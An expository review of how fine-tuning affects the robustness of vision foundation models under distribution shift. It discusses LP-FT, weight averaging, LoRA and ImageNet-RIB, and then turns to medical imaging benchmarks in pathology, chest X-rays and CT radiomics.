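Most developers fine-tune a pretrained model on their own labelled data. If this removes the model's robustness, they have less reason to prefer a foundation model to a narrower supervised one. If broad pretraining makes classifiers robust in general, that robustness should survive brief fine-tuning on a narrower task. A theorem by Cohen-Wang and colleagues seems to support this for some shifts, since fine-tuning doesn't change a linear classifier's weights for features that never vary in the labelled data.

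### How fine-tuning can distort features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that in a network with more than one layer, leaving some weights unchanged can itself cause errors. Fine-tuning usually starts with a new output layer whose weights are random or zero. While this layer learns, the encoder beneath it also changes, but mainly in the directions that the reference data cover. The output layer therefore ends up suited to the changed features. Shifted data also produce features that have changed less, which the output layer no longer fits.

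In a small invented example, a model has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The encoder computes a single feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and the output layer multiplies it by $v$ to give a score. Suppose the correct score is $2x_1 + 2x_2$ and pretraining has already found the ideal feature, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so the correct output weight is $v = 2$. In the reference data $x_2$ is always zero, and the only training example is $(1, 0)$, with a target score of 2.

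A linear probe leaves the encoder alone and learns $v = 2$, which is right for every input. Fine-tuning from $v = 0$ reduces the squared error $(vb_1 - 2)^2$ by changing $v$ and $b_1$ together. Since $b_2$ doesn't appear in this error, it stays at 1. With very small training steps, $b_1^2$ and $v^2$ grow at the same rate, so $b_1^2 - v^2$ keeps its starting value of 1. Training ends when $vb_1 = 2$, which gives

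$$v^2(v^2 + 1) = 4, \qquad v \approx 1.25, \qquad b_1 \approx 1.60.$$

The fine-tuned score is $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$, which is correct on the reference data but gives $x_2$ too little weight. For the new input $(-1, 1.2)$, the correct score is 0.4 and the fine-tuned score is −0.5, so a classifier that uses the sign of the score would choose the wrong class. Stopping early would not help, because $v$ rises steadily from 0 to 1.25 and is further from 2 at every earlier point.

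As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues propose fitting a linear probe first and then fine-tuning from there, which they call LP-FT. In the example, fine-tuning would start from $v = 2$, where the error is already zero, so nothing would change. The probe alone would be enough here because the features are ideal, but real pretrained features are imperfect, and fine-tuning can improve them for the task.

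Kumar and colleagues prove general versions of this for two-layer linear networks. They assume good pretrained features and shifted data that extend outside the directions covered by the reference data. Their lower bound on fine-tuning's shifted error increases with the gap between the starting output layer $v_0$ and the best one $v_\star$, measured by

$$\varphi^2 = \left|(v_0 \cdot v_\star)^2 - (v_\star \cdot v_\star)^2\right|.$$

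They then tested real networks on ten shifts. The pretrained models included CLIP and versions of MoCo, a contrastive method that uses images alone. The table gives percent correct, first as averages and then for two individual shifts.

| Method | Reference average | Shifted average | DomainNet, from sketches to other pictures | CIFAR-10.1, a close copy of CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 | 92.3 |
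| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 | 93.5 |

The linear probe beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts, all except the two mildest, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2. This fits the theory, which predicts that fine-tuning does harm only when the shift is large. The probe's average lead of 7 points somewhat overstates the usual difference, because it falls to 5 points without DomainNet. DomainNet had only about 20,000 labelled images, and the probe also beat fine-tuning on its reference data.

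The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence that LP-FT works. On Living17, fine-tuning moved the representations of reference images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. This difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is small. LP-FT moved both by less than a tenth as much. Early stopping did not close the accuracy gap between fine-tuning and linear probing in real networks. Even when Kumar and colleagues used labels from the shifted test sets to decide when to stop, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for the linear probe.

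### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

A random output layer can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP loses robustness even when fine-tuning starts from its zero-shot classifier. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned CLIP in this way and then averaged each weight with its value before fine-tuning. If $\theta_0$ stands for the zero-shot model's weights and $\theta_1$ for the fine-tuned ones, the final weights are

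$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This method, WiSE-FT, produces a single network that costs no more to run than the original. The next table shows percent correct for a large CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Averaged, $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
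| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning improved accuracy on ImageNet-V2 but lowered it by 12 points on ImageNet-A and 9 on ImageNet-R. The averaged model was more accurate than the other two on all six test sets, so here a developer didn't have to choose between accuracy on the reference distribution and accuracy on shifted ones.

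Averaging the weights helps partly because the more confident classifier has more influence on the result. This is easiest to see when only the output layer changes, since averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two classifiers' scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot classifier was more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet images. If the zero-shot classifier scores the right class for a sketch 3 points above its nearest rival, and the fine-tuned classifier scores it 1 point below the same rival, the average puts it 1 point ahead.

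This reasoning doesn't carry over to a whole network, whose output is not linear in its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starts usually gives a useless network. Averaging works for CLIP because accuracy stays high along the straight line between the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights. This may be because fine-tuning doesn't move the weights very far, but Wortsman and colleagues leave the exact explanation open.

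Their results also show that a developer who validates only on reference data could easily lose robustness without noticing. Two fine-tuning runs whose learning rates differed by a factor of ten were 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but as much as 8 points apart on the shifted sets. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 requires no labels from the shifted sets, and on the ImageNet shifts it gave accuracy within half a point of the best value's on average. It can still be a poor choice elsewhere. On one set of video frames, the zero-shot model scored 95.8%, the fine-tuned model 66.5% and the equal average ($\alpha = 0.5$) 89.7%.

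The two WILDS tasks are different because zero-shot CLIP was poor at both. Fine-tuning greatly improved performance on the shifted data, and averaging the fine-tuned model with the much weaker zero-shot one improved it further. For the satellite images of FMoW, accuracy in the worst region was 23.8% zero-shot, 46.0% after fine-tuning and 49.5% after averaging. For animals at new camera sites in iWildCam, the corresponding F1 scores were 15.5, 39.9 and 46.1. Avoiding fine-tuning to protect CLIP's robustness would therefore give much worse results on specialised tasks like these.

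Models pretrained on images alone have no zero-shot classifier to average with the fine-tuned model. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) instead averages a linear-probe model with one that was linear-probed and then fine-tuned (LP-FT), so averaging doesn't strictly require pretraining on captions.

### Large losses after fine-tuning on small datasets

Most developers have far fewer labelled images than ImageNet contains. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, studied smaller fine-tuning sets with a benchmark called ImageNet-RIB. It uses eight ImageNet test sets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet, ImageNet-C and two sets of images converted to cartoons and drawings. The researchers fine-tuned a model on one set and measured how its accuracy changed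 on the other seven. For fine-tuning set $i$, the score is

$$RI_i = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j \neq i}\left(A_i^{(j)} - A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}\right),$$

where $A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}$ and $A_i^{(j)}$ are the accuracies on set $j$ before and after. They repeated this for every set and averaged the eight scores.

In the main experiments, every model had already learned ImageNet's classes from the full labelled training set. The next table gives the average change, in percentage points, for one network design with four kinds of pretraining. The two ImageNet collections have class labels, while the two much larger web collections have captions. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights most important for earlier training.

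| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-21K | OpenAI's CLIP data | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.0 | −38.1 |
| LP-FT | +2.3 | −2.6 | −36.9 | −37.1 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | +1.7 | −18.1 | −21.6 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | +2.8 | +0.6 | −12.7 | −12.5 |
| Linear probe | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The models with the largest pretraining sets lost the most accuracy and finished with the lowest. The LAION-2B model's average on the shifted sets fell from about 60% to just over 20%, while the ImageNet model stayed above 40%. LP-FT hardly helped the CLIP models, probably because they already had a trained output layer. The distortion that Kumar and colleagues describe is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the loss.

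Some of this loss might not be a loss of robustness in the usual sense. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each cover only 200 classes, so a model fine-tuned on one of them could forget the other ImageNet classes. Hwang and colleagues checked whether the unusual images were responsible by fine-tuning on ImageNet's ordinary validation images, which cover all 1,000 classes. The OpenAI model still fell from 47.3% to 13.9% on ImageNet-A and lost 31 points on ImageNet-R, which neither missing classes nor unusual styles can explain.

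The size of the fine-tuning set is a better explanation. The same CLIP models had been the most accurate on nearly all the shifted sets after training on the whole of ImageNet, and collapsed only after further training on a much smaller set. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION-2B model directly on subsets of ImageNet, the smaller subsets did more damage. Accuracy on ImageNet also fell below the zero-shot level, so a developer could at least notice that kind of failure by comparing the fine-tuned and zero-shot models on held-out reference data.

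Fine-tuning did more damage to models pretrained on more data, and model size doesn't explain why. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned three CLIP models of the same design, pretrained on 100 million, 400 million and two billion LAION images. The models lost 7.3, 23.8 and 33.0 points respectively, although those pretrained on more images had started out more accurate. The researchers say they don't know the mechanism.

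Hwang and colleagues used one training recipe for very different models. It may have suited CLIP badly, since Wortsman and colleagues found CLIP very sensitive to the learning rate. But Hwang and colleagues report that the losses persisted with much smaller learning rates. Choosing the best epoch on held-out data from the fine-tuning set didn't help the LAION-2B model either. The results are good evidence that routine fine-tuning on a few thousand images can ruin a CLIP model, but weaker evidence that careful fine-tuning must do so.

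### Newer models and low-rank adaptation

SigLIP 2, released in 2025, also lost robustness on ImageNet-RIB. Starting from its zero-shot classifier, it lost 25.7 points after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 37.4 for a LAION-2B model of similar size. Protective methods also worked much better on SigLIP 2. WiSE-FT reduced its loss to 7.3 points and elastic weight consolidation to 3.1, while the LAION-2B model still lost 23.2 and 13.1 points with the same methods.

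There is less evidence for the latest models. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) compares several newer methods for preserving robustness, but its main results are for one of OpenAI's original CLIP models. Hwang and colleagues' comparisons don't include a large model pretrained on images alone, such as DINOv3, so it is unknown how much robustness such a model loses after similar fine-tuning.

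Many developers now avoid full fine-tuning and use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W^*$ and learns a correction made from two thin matrices,

$$W = W^* + BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. For a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, a rank of $r = 8$ means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) argues that this restriction implicitly keeps the model close to its pretrained state.

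LoRA's results on ImageNet-RIB are mixed. CLIP models already fine-tuned on ImageNet lost only 3.6 points with LoRA, about a tenth of what they lost with full fine-tuning. SigLIP 2 lost 20.7 points with LoRA, slightly less than with full fine-tuning. A LAION-2B model that started from its zero-shot classifier lost 52.5 points with LoRA, more than with full fine-tuning. Its average accuracy fell from 53.5% to about 1%, which suggests that the training settings were unsuitable, so this result is weak evidence about properly tuned LoRA. Still, LoRA doesn't guarantee robustness, because a low rank limits the number of directions in which a matrix can change but not how far it moves in them.

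LoRA can also match or beat full fine-tuning on ordinary test data. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports average accuracies of 74.5% for rank-8 LoRA and 71.8% for full fine-tuning. This removes one reason to avoid LoRA, but it doesn't show that LoRA preserves robustness, because the tests didn't involve distribution shift.

### Unlabelled data from the shifted distribution

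Developers sometimes know where they will use a classifier and can collect unlabelled examples from there. A hospital, for instance, can scan its own slides before anyone labels them. Further pretraining on these examples adapts a model to one particular distribution shift.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this on WILDS with two kinds of method that had worked well on other test sets. One was self-supervised pretraining on the unlabelled data, using SwAV for images and masked prediction for text, followed by fine-tuning on the labelled data. The other was Noisy Student, in which a first classifier guesses labels for the unlabelled images and a second trains on both those guesses and the real labels. The table gives scores on the shifted data.

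| | Camelyon17, accuracy | FMoW, accuracy in worst region | iWildCam, F1 | Amazon reviews, accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of unlabelled data | Test hospital | Test years and regions | Other new cameras | Test reviewers |
| Labelled data only | 82.0 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 54.2 |
| Self-supervised pretraining | 91.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 | 53.9 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 | – |

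The gain on the tumour slides was large and nearly closed the gap with the training hospitals, where the pretrained network scored 92.3%. Pretraining also reduced the standard deviation between training runs from 7.4 points to 2.0. But the network trained only on labelled data had already gained 11 points from random changes to the training images, including colour changes that imitate different stains. A specialist could make those changes without any slides from the new hospital.

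Other methods did worse than using the labelled data alone. One of them, which trains the network to remove information about which hospital an image came from, scored 68.4% at the new hospital. This fits Shen and colleagues' theory, described earlier, that a classifier can generalise even when its representation still separates the domains.

The failures on iWildCam and the Amazon reviews probably have different causes. The extra wildlife photographs came from different cameras than the test photographs, so they may not have covered the relevant backgrounds and lighting. For the reviews, Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the language model's original pretraining text was already similar. The score also measures performance on reviewers for whom the classifier does badly, and more unlabelled text doesn't show how those people rate products. Labels were much more useful where the researchers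 had them. Training on the real labels of the extra satellite images raised accuracy in the worst region to 58.7%.

In *Self-Soupervision*, Fuller, Green and Shelhamer (2026) combine pretraining on shifted data with model soups, which average the weights of several networks fine-tuned in different ways from the same starting weights. They started with a network pretrained by masked prediction on ImageNet and gave four copies further self-supervised training on half of LAION-C's distorted images, without labels. They then fine-tuned the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs with different settings, averaged the weights of all the resulting networks and tested the averaged network on the other half of LAION-C.

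Accuracy on LAION-C was 29.5%, compared with 22.1% for an ordinary soup, while accuracy on ImageNet stayed at about 79%. Most of the gain came from further pretraining on the distorted images rather than from the new way of mixing, since an ordinary soup made after the same pretraining reached 27.4%. Fuller and colleagues acknowledge that their largest gains require unlabelled data from the shifted distribution, and that their other gains are mostly about a percentage point or less.

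The benefit was also specific to the kind of distortion. Adding images from ImageNet-C gave 23.3% accuracy on LAION-C, barely above the 22.9% that the same method reached using only ImageNet photographs. Training on LAION-C's distortions raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by only 0.2 points. This supports the view that robustness comes from training on similar images, so a hospital should collect slides from the scanner and staining process it will use.

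## Medical images from other hospitals

Hospitals differ in their scanners, laboratory procedures, patients and diagnostic habits, so a medical classifier usually faces a natural distribution shift when another hospital adopts it. Its mistakes can lead to a missed cancer or an unnecessary operation. Medical researchers therefore value external validation, testing a model on patients from institutions that provided no training data. It is harder to guarantee that a foundation model has seen no data from the external hospital, because its pretraining data may include images from there.

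Ordinary held-out tests can be very misleading in pathology, where one slide yields many patches. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) cites an analysis by Bussola and colleagues, who found that putting patches from one patient in both the training and test sets can inflate performance estimates by up to 41%. Testing on different patients avoids that error, but their slides may still come from the same hospital as the training slides and share their stain and scanner.

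### How strongly pathology models encode the hospital

De Jong and colleagues used Phikon-v2's representations to predict which medical centre a tissue patch came from, with almost perfect accuracy. Their test set had 2,000 patches from five centres and five types of cancer, all taken from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection. Each cancer came from a different organ, so predicting the cancer type amounted to recognising the organ.

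They also introduced a robustness index, which measures whether a model's representations group patches by biology or by centre. For each of the $n$ patches, they found the $k = 50$ patches with the most similar representations. If patch $i$ has cancer type $y_i$ and centre $c_i$, and its $j$-th neighbour has cancer type $y_{ij}$ and centre $c_{ij}$, the index is

$$R_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}(y_{ij}=y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}(c_{ij}=c_i)},$$

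where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Above 1, neighbours share a patch's cancer type more often than its centre. The next table is an invented example with two patches, five neighbours each and two hospitals, A and B.

| Patch | Its five nearest neighbours | Same tissue | Same hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, A | Breast A, breast A, colon A, colon A, breast B | 3 | 4 |
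| Colon, B | Breast B, breast B, breast B, colon B, colon A | 2 | 4 |

The index is $(3+2)/(4+4)$, or about 0.63. The second patch also shows how a hospital's signature can cause an error. A classifier that takes a vote among the five neighbours would label this colon patch as breast tissue, because three of the neighbours are breast patches, all from the colon patch's own hospital. De Jong and colleagues call such neighbours same-center confounders.

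To measure their effect, the researchers looked at misclassified breast and colon patches. All five centres supplied both tissues, so by chance about 20% of a patch's wrong-class neighbours should come from its own centre. The share was higher for every model, and for Phikon-v2 more than 95% of the closest wrong-class neighbours came from the same centre.

The index was 0.74 for Phikon-v2, 0.84 for its predecessor Phikon, 0.88 for UNI, 0.93 for both UNI2-h and Virchow, and 1.2 for Virchow2, the only model above 1. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, Virchow2 was also the only model whose representations predicted cancer type better than they predicted the medical centre.

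De Jong and colleagues write that the index would approach infinity if a representation ignored the centre completely, but some neighbours would still come from the same centre by chance. On their data, a representation that grouped patches perfectly by cancer type and ignored the centre would score about 4. One with no information about either would score about 1, because a random neighbour has a 21% chance of sharing a patch's cancer type and the same chance of sharing its centre. Such a model could score higher than most of the ten, so the index means little without the model's accuracy.

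Pretraining on a hospital's slides does not seem to stop a model's representations from encoding which hospital the slides came from. Phikon's developers pretrained it on patches from TCGA, the same collection as the test patches, and its index was still only 0.84. But a linear classifier on its representations identified the cancer type for 83% of patches, compared with 71% for UNI, which was pretrained on proprietary data. Pretraining on TCGA may have helped Phikon classify the tissue, as the second view would predict, without removing the signature of the centre.

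### Larger pretraining sets and attempts at correction

Kömen and colleagues extended the test to 20 models with PathoROB, a public benchmark that covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Its version of the index runs from 0 to 1, so its scores are not comparable with those above. The scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, as Ebbert and Della Corte report, and had a correlation of 0.692 with the size of the pretraining set. A figure reproduced in HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI* shows that a linear probe could identify the source centre of most patches with every model. Virchow2's representations separated normal tissue from tumour first and centres second.

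Models with more pretraining data often differ in other ways too, so the correlation doesn't prove that more data makes a model robust. Results for successive versions of the same model are mixed on de Jong and colleagues' index. Virchow2 had about twice as many pretraining slides as Virchow and scored higher, and UNI2 had at least three times as many as UNI and scored slightly higher. But Phikon-v2 had more than ten times as many pretraining patches as Phikon and scored lower.

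Kömen and colleagues also tried to remove the centre's influence. They combined stain normalisation, which recolours slides to match a reference, with batch correction, which adjusts the representations to reduce differences between centres. According to Ebbert and Della Corte, the combination did not eliminate the drop in performance across centres.

Training the encoder further seems to reduce the signature more. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) applies this approach to ten models, including Virchow2 and both versions of Phikon. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that PathoROB scores rose by between 0.048 and 0.366 for every model tested, and that most ended near 0.9. On the TCGA part of the benchmark, patches had slightly fewer neighbours of their own class after this training.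 Higher PathoROB scores are still only indirect evidence that a tumour classifier would do better at a new hospital.

### When the hospital's signature causes errors

A representation that encodes which hospital an image came from is mainly a risk when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the labelled data. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) found that site information can hurt classifiers when the labelled data are imbalanced, which fits the third view. It did not test sites absent from the training data.

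Ebbert and Della Corte studied a related problem, the features that distinguish one slide from another. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the pattern of its glands, and whether they see Gleason pattern 3 or 4 can determine whether a patient is monitored or treated. The benchmark has nine biopsy slides, each from a different patient at Radboud, a Dutch university hospital, so it tests generalisation to new patients but not to new hospitals.

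The researchers labelled patches as benign or by their main Gleason pattern, and classified each one by its five nearest neighbours in a model's representation. They first used training patches from the same slide, then patches from the other eight slides. They also measured how well the representations could predict which slide a patch came from. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Model | Trained on the same slide | Trained on other slides | Slide identified |
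|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 71.5 | 50.8 | 80.7 |
| Virchow2 | 71.8 | 47.2 | 81.0 |
| UNI | 76.7 | 51.9 | 84.6 |
| UNI2 | 71.5 | 47.6 | 85.0 |
| Phikon | 74.6 | 47.7 | 84.6 |
| Phikon-v2 | 72.2 | 47.2 | 85.0 |
| HistoEncoder | 79.6 | 59.7 | 90.3 |

Accuracy was 20 to 27 points lower on a new slide. (The paper lists a gap of 20.2 points for Virchow2, but the two accuracies it reports for that model differ by 24.6.) Part of the drop probably comes from the mix of patterns on each slide, which only a classifier trained on the same slide can exploit. Judging by the benchmark's patch counts, always choosing a slide's most common class would be right about 55% of the time on average, compared with about 46% for always choosing pattern 4, the most common class overall. Results on new slides were weak even against the 46% baseline, which four of the seven models beat by less than two points.

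HistoEncoder, a small model pretrained only on prostate tissue, had the strongest slide signature of the seven models but was also the most accurate on new slides. Virchow2, which had the best robustness index in de Jong and colleagues' study, tied for the lowest accuracy. Nine slides are too few for a firm ranking, but the result is a reason not to choose a model by how little it encodes the slide or the hospital. It also suggests that pretraining on the relevant tissue can matter more than pretraining on a broad range of tissue.

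### Whether supervised models do better

De Jong and colleagues tested only pathology foundation models, so their results don't show that supervised networks encode the centre less. Training on labels might make a network ignore the stain, but only if the stain doesn't help predict the labels in the training data. Koh and colleagues' tumour network, trained only on labelled data, lost so much accuracy at a new hospital that it must have depended heavily on features that differ between hospitals. On the same data, Sagawa and colleagues did clearly better by pretraining on the new hospital's unlabelled slides, but a foundation model pretrained on other hospitals' slides wouldn't have that advantage.

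*The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) provides more general support for foundation models. It compared twelve pathology foundation models with ResNets, using eleven realistic changes to the images and a form of cross-validation that makes the training and test data dissimilar. The foundation models were consistently more robust and generalised better across domains. Mid-sized models such as UNI2 and Virchow2 matched or outperformed larger ones. The result is weaker evidence against the fourth view than it may seem, because the baselines were standard networks rather than systems that specialists had built for one diagnosis.

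Specialised systems can also generalise reasonably well. Ebbert and Della Corte report that winning entries in the PANDA challenge, a competition to grade prostate biopsies, scored above 0.93 for agreement with the reference grades, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In external validation, they scored 0.862 on American patients and 0.868 on European patients. Foundation models don't avoid such losses altogether. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* cites an independent clinical benchmark of pathology models in which no model was best throughout and performance still varied appreciably between sites.

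### Few labels at the new hospital

Some of the best-known evidence for medical pretraining concerns how many labels a new hospital has to supply. Azizi and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called REMEDIS in *Robust and data-efficient generalization of self-supervised machine learning for diagnostic imaging*. It pretrains a model on labelled everyday photographs, then on unlabelled medical images using contrastive learning, and finally fine-tunes it on diagnostic labels.

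Azizi and colleagues tested REMEDIS on six kinds of medical imaging and 15 test datasets. On reference data, it improved diagnostic accuracy by up to 11.5% over strong supervised baselines. Under distribution shift, it needed only 1% to 33% of the retraining data to match supervised models retrained on all of it. This could greatly benefit a hospital that can label a few hundred images but not several thousand. The results don't show that the classifier would be accurate without any local labels, and some of the improvement may come from the labelled photographs used in the first stage.

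RETFound, a model for photographs and scans of the retina, relies more on unlabelled medical data. In *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) pretrained it on 1.6 million unlabelled images by masked prediction. After fine-tuning, it detected several eye diseases better than the comparison models and needed fewer labels. It also outperformed them when fine-tuned to grade diabetic eye disease on one public dataset and tested on others. Both the first and second views can explain this, since RETFound's pretraining was broad but used the kind of image it would later classify.

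### Chest X-rays

Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, compared eight pretrained encoders with SegFormer, a supervised network trained from scratch. The tasks were to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in 4,758 images from a public dataset and an enlarged heart in 5,000 images from their own institution. They used cross-validation with no patient in more than one fold, but did not test the models at an external hospital.

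For pneumothorax, linear probes on the six medical encoders had a ROC-AUC of 0.877 to 0.964, compared with 0.870 and 0.871 for two general-purpose encoders and 0.89 for SegFormer. None of the probes differed significantly from SegFormer, though a test based on five rounds of cross-validation could easily miss a real difference. After fine-tuning, only Ark+ was significantly better than SegFormer. It had been pretrained on labelled X-rays from many datasets, so its success is evidence for broad medical training but not for unlabelled data. RAD-DINO, pretrained on X-ray images alone, reached 0.924 after fine-tuning and was also among the best.

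In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned networks on 153,255 images from MIMIC-CXR, an American collection, to predict six findings and whether the X-ray was normal. They then tested the networks on images from other hospitals, using two more American collections, ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. None of the pretraining used medical images. The table gives ROC-AUC as a percentage, with the drop from the internal score in brackets.

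| Network | Pretraining | ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | ImageNet with labels | 76.7 (0.9) | 79.7 (2.3) |
| Vision transformer | DINOv2 | 77.3 (1.4) | 80.1 (2.7) |
| Vision transformer | DINOv3 | 78.0 (1.2) | 80.6 (2.3) |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet with labels | 77.0 (1.5) | 79.8 (2.7) |
| ConvNeXt | DINOv3 | 78.3 (1.0) | 80.7 (2.6) |

DINOv3 beat ImageNet pretraining by 0.9 to 1.3 points on the external data and by 0.7 to 1.6 points on the internal data. Pretraining without labels therefore made the classifier slightly better at every hospital but did little to reduce the loss from changing hospitals. That loss was modest for every network, perhaps because the three collections are large and come from the same country. The results above are for 512 × 512 pixel images. At the usual 224 × 224, DINOv3 had no consistent advantage over DINOv2 in the wider study.

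How the model was adapted mattered more than how it was pretrained. The largest DINOv3 model, a general-purpose encoder with about 7 billion parameters, was kept fixed, and a lightweight classifier was trained on its outputs. On ordinary held-out X-rays at 512 pixels, this did 3 to 5 points worse than the best fine-tuned networks, which had fewer than 90 million parameters. Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning also made results 1.3 to 5.1 points worse.

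In another experiment, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones. Large X-ray collections can contain wrong labels too, because the labels often come from software that makes mistakes when searching radiologists' reports. The experiment used 15,000 training images from VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese dataset labelled by radiologists. With the original labels, a vision transformer scored 90.3 with DINOv3 pretraining and 86.4 with ImageNet pretraining. With 40% of the labels corrupted, it scored 77.9 with DINOv3 and 80.7 with ImageNet. The score for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, fell by 33.9 points with DINOv3 and 1.2 points with ImageNet.

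However, DINOv3's lead did not shrink steadily, as it widened to 7.3 points at 20% corruption. The ImageNet network therefore scored about 77 at that level, but higher at 40%. This odd result suggests that scores vary a lot between training runs. The experiment shows that DINOv3 is not reliably resistant to bad labels, but it covered only one network and one dataset, so it does not show that ImageNet pretraining is generally safer.

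### CT scans and hand-designed features

Radiomics is a well-established, narrower alternative to foundation models for CT scans. Someone first outlines the tumour. Software then uses fixed formulas to compute about a hundred numbers describing its shape, brightness and texture, and a supervised classifier learns from these numbers.

In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Renal Lesion Stratification in CT*, Häntze, de Boer and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish six classes of kidney lesion, including cysts and several types of tumour. They used 2,854 lesions from their own patients and a public dataset, and tested the classifiers on 234 lesions from The Cancer Imaging Archive, another public source. They used three medical foundation models as fixed encoders and also fine-tuned one of them, FMCIB. According to the abstract, the ResNet-50 baseline in the table was trained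 from scratch, but according to the methods section it started from ImageNet weights.

| Method | Internal ROC-AUC, six classes | External ROC-AUC, four classes |
|---|---|---|
| Radiomics | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| MMM | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| FMCIB, fixed | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| FMCIB, fine-tuned | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| CT-FM | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Most external scores are higher because two difficult classes were missing from the external set. On the same four classes, radiomics scored 0.89 internally and 0.88 externally, so its score barely fell at new hospitals. Externally, it beat the best foundation model by 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.18). This is strong evidence for the fourth view, since a narrower method was more accurate and remained stable under a natural shift.

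Häntze and colleagues suggest that foundation models capture large structures better than the fine texture inside a lesion, which contributed most to the radiomics classifier. The way the images were prepared may also have hurt the foundation models' performance. For example, the researchers resized each lesion to a fixed size for FMCIB, which could remove information about its size and texture, while the radiomics software measured lesions on a millimetre scale.

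The success of texture features is a little surprising. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* (Missaoui, Saadaoui and colleagues, 2026) reports that brightness and texture features are especially sensitive to scanner settings, such as slice thickness and the way software reconstructs the image, while shape features are more stable. The kidney study may have avoided this problem because its training scans came from two sources and many years, so their settings probably varied. A radiomics classifier trained on scans from one machine could do much worse.

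The results for lung cancer are closer. In *Foundation Models vs. Radiomics for Lung Computed Tomography*, Neukirch, Maurer and Strodthoff (2026) trained classifiers on 338 patients from the LUNG1 dataset and tested them on another 84 patients from LUNG1 and 211 from a second dataset, LUNG2. Two of their foundation models, Curia and Curia-2, had learned from unlabelled radiology images, and the third was DINOv3. They paired each of these models and two kinds of radiomics with seven classifiers, and scored each combination by the lower of its two ROC-AUCs.

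Radiomics scored best at telling early from advanced tumours, at 0.722, and Curia scored best at identifying squamous cell carcinoma, a type of lung cancer, at 0.632. The methods were roughly equal at predicting two-year survival, though Curia variants had slightly higher top scores and radiomics had a higher median. Radiomics also did best at predicting tumour volume, but the researchers call this test partly circular because the label and the radiomics features came from the same tumour outline. DINOv3 was usually a little behind Curia, either because it lacked medical pretraining or because it received smaller images.

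ROC-AUC on the three clinical tasks was typically 0.05 to 0.08 lower on LUNG2. The best scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the external results to pick the best of well over a hundred combinations. Only 63 external patients had survival data, so chance alone could move an individual survival score by about 0.07. The combination they recommend as a safe default, based on Curia, scored 0.543 for survival, hardly better than guessing. Neither approach, foundation models or radiomics, seems ready to predict survival at another hospital.

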